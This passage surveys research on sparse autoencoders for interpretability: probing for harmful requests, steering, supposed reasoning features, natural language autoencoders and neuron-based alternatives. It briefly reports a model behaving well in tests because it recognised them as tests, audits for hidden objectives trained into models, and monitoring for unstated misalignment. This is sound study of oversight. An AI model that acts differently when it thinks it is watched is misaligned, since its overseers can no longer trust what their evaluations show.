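*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers had also hoped SAEs would help find spurious correlations, spot poor datasets and build probes that use several tokens, but simple methods gave similar results. They repeatedly found that an SAE looked promising until they improved the baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

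The choice of threshold probably doesn't explain this. According to the same post, reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks, because newer SAE designs have improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity without a clear matching improvement on those tasks. In SAEBench, too, the designs with the best reconstruction often weren't the best at probing.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result, which was more persuasive because several of them had developed JumpReLU SAEs and Gemma Scope. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They expected a probe built from a few SAE latents to generalise better than a linear probe, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details of the training prompts.

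They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and collected activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The probes' training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training set.

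| Probe | Prompts like those in training | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Couldn't fit even the training set | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good | Distinctly worse |

Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's responses, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about as well as fine-tuning the old ones, and adding the probes' training prompts to the data made no clear difference.

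They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that most public SAEs are too sparse, a higher L0 might preserve more of that information. The experiments can't show whether another activation function would help, since Gemma Scope uses only JumpReLU.

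As on *SynthSAEBench*, a JumpReLU latent could in principle have matched the linear probe, but SAE training didn't produce such a latent. Smith and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the probe learned the mixture. Or the model may have a single feature for harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn.

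### Steering

On steering, Smith and colleagues cite AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. Wu and colleagues also used SAEs from Gemma Scope.

A threshold can affect steering only indirectly, by influencing which directions the SAE learns. To steer with a latent, researchers usually add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, which bypasses the encoder and its threshold. *AbsTopK* reported better steering than TopK, but its results were about the same as those of difference-in-means.

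Choosing the right latent may matter more. People label a latent using examples that activate it, but what activates a latent can differ from what it causes the model to do, so a latent with a convincing label can be a poor one to steer with. In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

SAEs have outperformed simpler methods in some comparisons. In one experiment with scarce labelled data, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching off SAE latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues count this among the few positive results with clear baselines, but they consider such settings somewhat niche. Regular expressions are a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

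### Supposed reasoning features

Several studies have used SAEs to look for latents that represent reasoning. They select the latents whose activations differ most between worked solutions and other text. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity makes an SAE especially likely to pick up such cues.

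In their simplified model, an activation from reasoning text has a fixed part, the cue, and a part that varies with how the reasoning is expressed. The varying part is spread evenly over many perpendicular directions, each with its own latent in the dictionary. If the cue has strength 1 and the varying part has a typical length of 1 spread over 100 directions, each of those directions has a typical strength of only 0.1. With λ = 0.5, an L1 penalty subtracts 0.25 from every strength, so the cue's strength falls to 0.75, but only about 0.2% of the varying part's squared length remains.

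A hard threshold avoids the shrinkage but still removes most of the varying part. With a threshold of 0.25, the cue keeps its full strength, but only about 10% of the varying part's squared length remains. Ma and colleagues also prove a similar result for TopK. But the argument depends on the varying part being spread thinly across many features. If each piece of reasoning instead used a few strong features from a large set, a sparse code could represent it well.

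Ma and colleagues then tested real SAEs in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Their main experiments used Gemma Scope 2's JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and another SAE on a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In each case they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text and ran two tests on them.

The simpler test took a few words that strongly activated a latent in reasoning text and inserted them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, some only slightly. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. These numbers may be slightly high because the study tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by its strongest response.

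For each latent that passed, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what the latent detected and generated counterexamples meant to show that it wasn't reasoning. In up to ten rounds, it wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and rephrased reasoning text so that it would no longer activate the latent. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

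These results are strong evidence against labelling a latent "reasoning" merely because it is more active on reasoning text. They are weaker evidence that SAEs are worse than other methods, because a determined search might also find counterexamples that a trained probe fails on. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the results also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents.

They steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates as an additional check:

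| Accuracy on | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (AIME) | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Science test (GPQA) | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the three improved accuracy. However, the intervention added the latent at twice its highest observed strength, which could have damaged the model's answers regardless of what the latent represented.

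Difficulty recovering features doesn't seem specific to one activation function either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on synthetic data, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. SAEs did much better on *SynthSAEBench*, so such figures depend heavily on how the data were made.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

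Comparisons with linear probes leave out one of the main reasons for training an SAE. To train a probe, someone has to think of a concept and collect labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, and researchers can find things they didn't expect by examining its latents.

During DeepMind's own negative study, Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data by examining the SAE probes. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected these differences before comparing the methods. Without the SAE, the linear probes might have learned the formatting and generalised less well, so the final comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. But the researchers thought they could have found the problem by other means given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find such correlations with simpler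 methods.

Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's work. Nanda says SAEs were "pretty great" at producing unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but did worse than probes and steering vectors at detecting or manipulating a known concept.

This strength suits audits of language models, because an auditor doesn't know in advance what is wrong. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, teams searched for a hidden objective that had been deliberately trained into a model, and SAEs were among the tools that helped them find it. But searching the training data by meaning also worked well. In another well-known success, researchers removed gender bias from a classifier by switching off SAE latents, but deleting gendered words from the text works well too.

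Such results weaken the SAE findings as evidence that anyone needs an SAE, but they don't make the findings wrong. For unexpected discoveries, a fair comparison would have to give people with and without an SAE the same time and access to the same model, then count the real problems each group found. Computing a probe's accuracy is much easier, which may be one reason published comparisons favour tasks with known concepts.

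### Descriptions in place of latents

Even when an SAE finds a useful latent, someone still has to work out what it represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of newer work on this problem, notes that tools such as SAEs produce complex outputs that don't explain themselves. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to study:

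1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's usual vector and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

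In an NLA, the text limits how much information can pass through, and there are no latents, thresholds or L0. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation as an input, so both copies start by learning from summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this they explain 30–40% of the variance, which further training raises to 60–80%. A separate penalty helps keep the descriptions readable.

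Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in other languages.

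They also tested NLAs on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents with NLAs found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents using the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused it. SAE research has mostly lacked comparisons like this, which measure whether a tool helps an investigator reach the right answer.

NLAs can also make things up. For example, the verbalizer may respond to a passage about a dynasty by naming a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given claim, and that the verbalizer might invent the thoughts a monitor is trying to detect.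 The label on an SAE latent can also be wrong, but the encoder weights show exactly why the latent was active.

A steering experiment provides some causal evidence that the descriptions contain real information. Before Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet with "rabbit", the NLA's description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, then converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

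For NLAs, as for SAEs, low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description. NLAs are also likely to need more compute, because a full language model has to write a passage for each activation, whereas an SAE's encoder needs one matrix multiplication and an activation function.

### The case for neurons

Another alternative is to use the model's own neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. They used this to trace which neurons contribute to a model's answers, without training an SAE.

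In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the more ambitious claim that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. InceptionV1, the image model behind some of those examples, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data.

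Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as two jobs rather than two versions of the same job. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later also to "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew, but someone looking only at the final examples might call the neuron polysemantic.

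The estimates also depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one examines. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. They removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert layers on each pass, and the language model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But even a small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute, as Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4.

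Thresholding seems useful even without an SAE. Keeping only the strongest activations on each pass resembles TopK, except that it selects among units the model already has. As with SAEs, the weak activations are the hardest to interpret. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the passages used for contrast were random text, which makes the task easier than separating closely related topics. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This restored 73% of the lost performance that such a replacement could restore.

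In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic fellowship project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They selected neurons without training a new model or using labels, mostly by reading descriptions of the neurons and the texts that activated them most. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Seeing which neurons had changed also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

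Neurons give similar detection results to SAEs. If neurons also do worse than trained classifiers, SAEs may fall short on these tasks more because the classifiers have labels than because of how SAEs select latents. Using neurons takes less compute because the model already contains them.

There are reasons to keep using SAEs despite this evidence. Most public SAEs operate on the residual stream, and MLP neurons don't provide a ready-made set of units for it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap note that models store facts across many neurons, so even an interpretable neuron may explain only a small part of a behaviour.

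In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) finds the results interesting and thinks it reasonable to expect that some apply to the leading laboratories' private architectures, but notes that nobody outside those laboratories knows. The post adds that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activations well on ordinary text might fail in those situations, as might an SAE latent's label.

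### How laboratories use SAEs now

After their probing study, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others. They thought the field had put too much effort into SAEs and advised researchers to work less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as a better example for future work because that design addressed a known failure, feature absorption.

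By December 2025, the DeepMind team had changed its approach more generally. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with a measurable task, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. Nanda's example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers reduced this recognition by subtracting a vector computed from contrasting prompts, without using an SAE.

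*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks. It argues that these methods take more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box, so if both are judged on the same task, researchers will end up pursuing whatever scores well on it, which may not be what leads to understanding. The objection has some force for SAEs, which were originally meant to decompose a network, but a tool that helps with understanding should eventually help with some task too.

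Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from that original purpose. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and working out how they interact. Since about the end of 2025, it has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their text alone.

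Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs in that work, according to the company's research notes of June 2026. They typically start with transcripts in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important latents that were active, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. They then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts, or in attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contributed to an output. They also have other tools for reading activations, including NLAs and the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to show which concepts a model represents there.

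The notes also describe two practical problems. An SAE encodes every token separately, so with an L0 of 50, a 1,000-token response gives 50,000 latent activations to read. Many of the latents represent syntax or particular words and are of little use to an auditor. Der, Kamath and Thompson therefore averaged the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which reduces those 50,000 activations to about 50.

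In a comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged SAE's latents to an ordinary SAE's as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identify specific words. In one example, where Qwen gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent was about incorrect answers to such puzzles.
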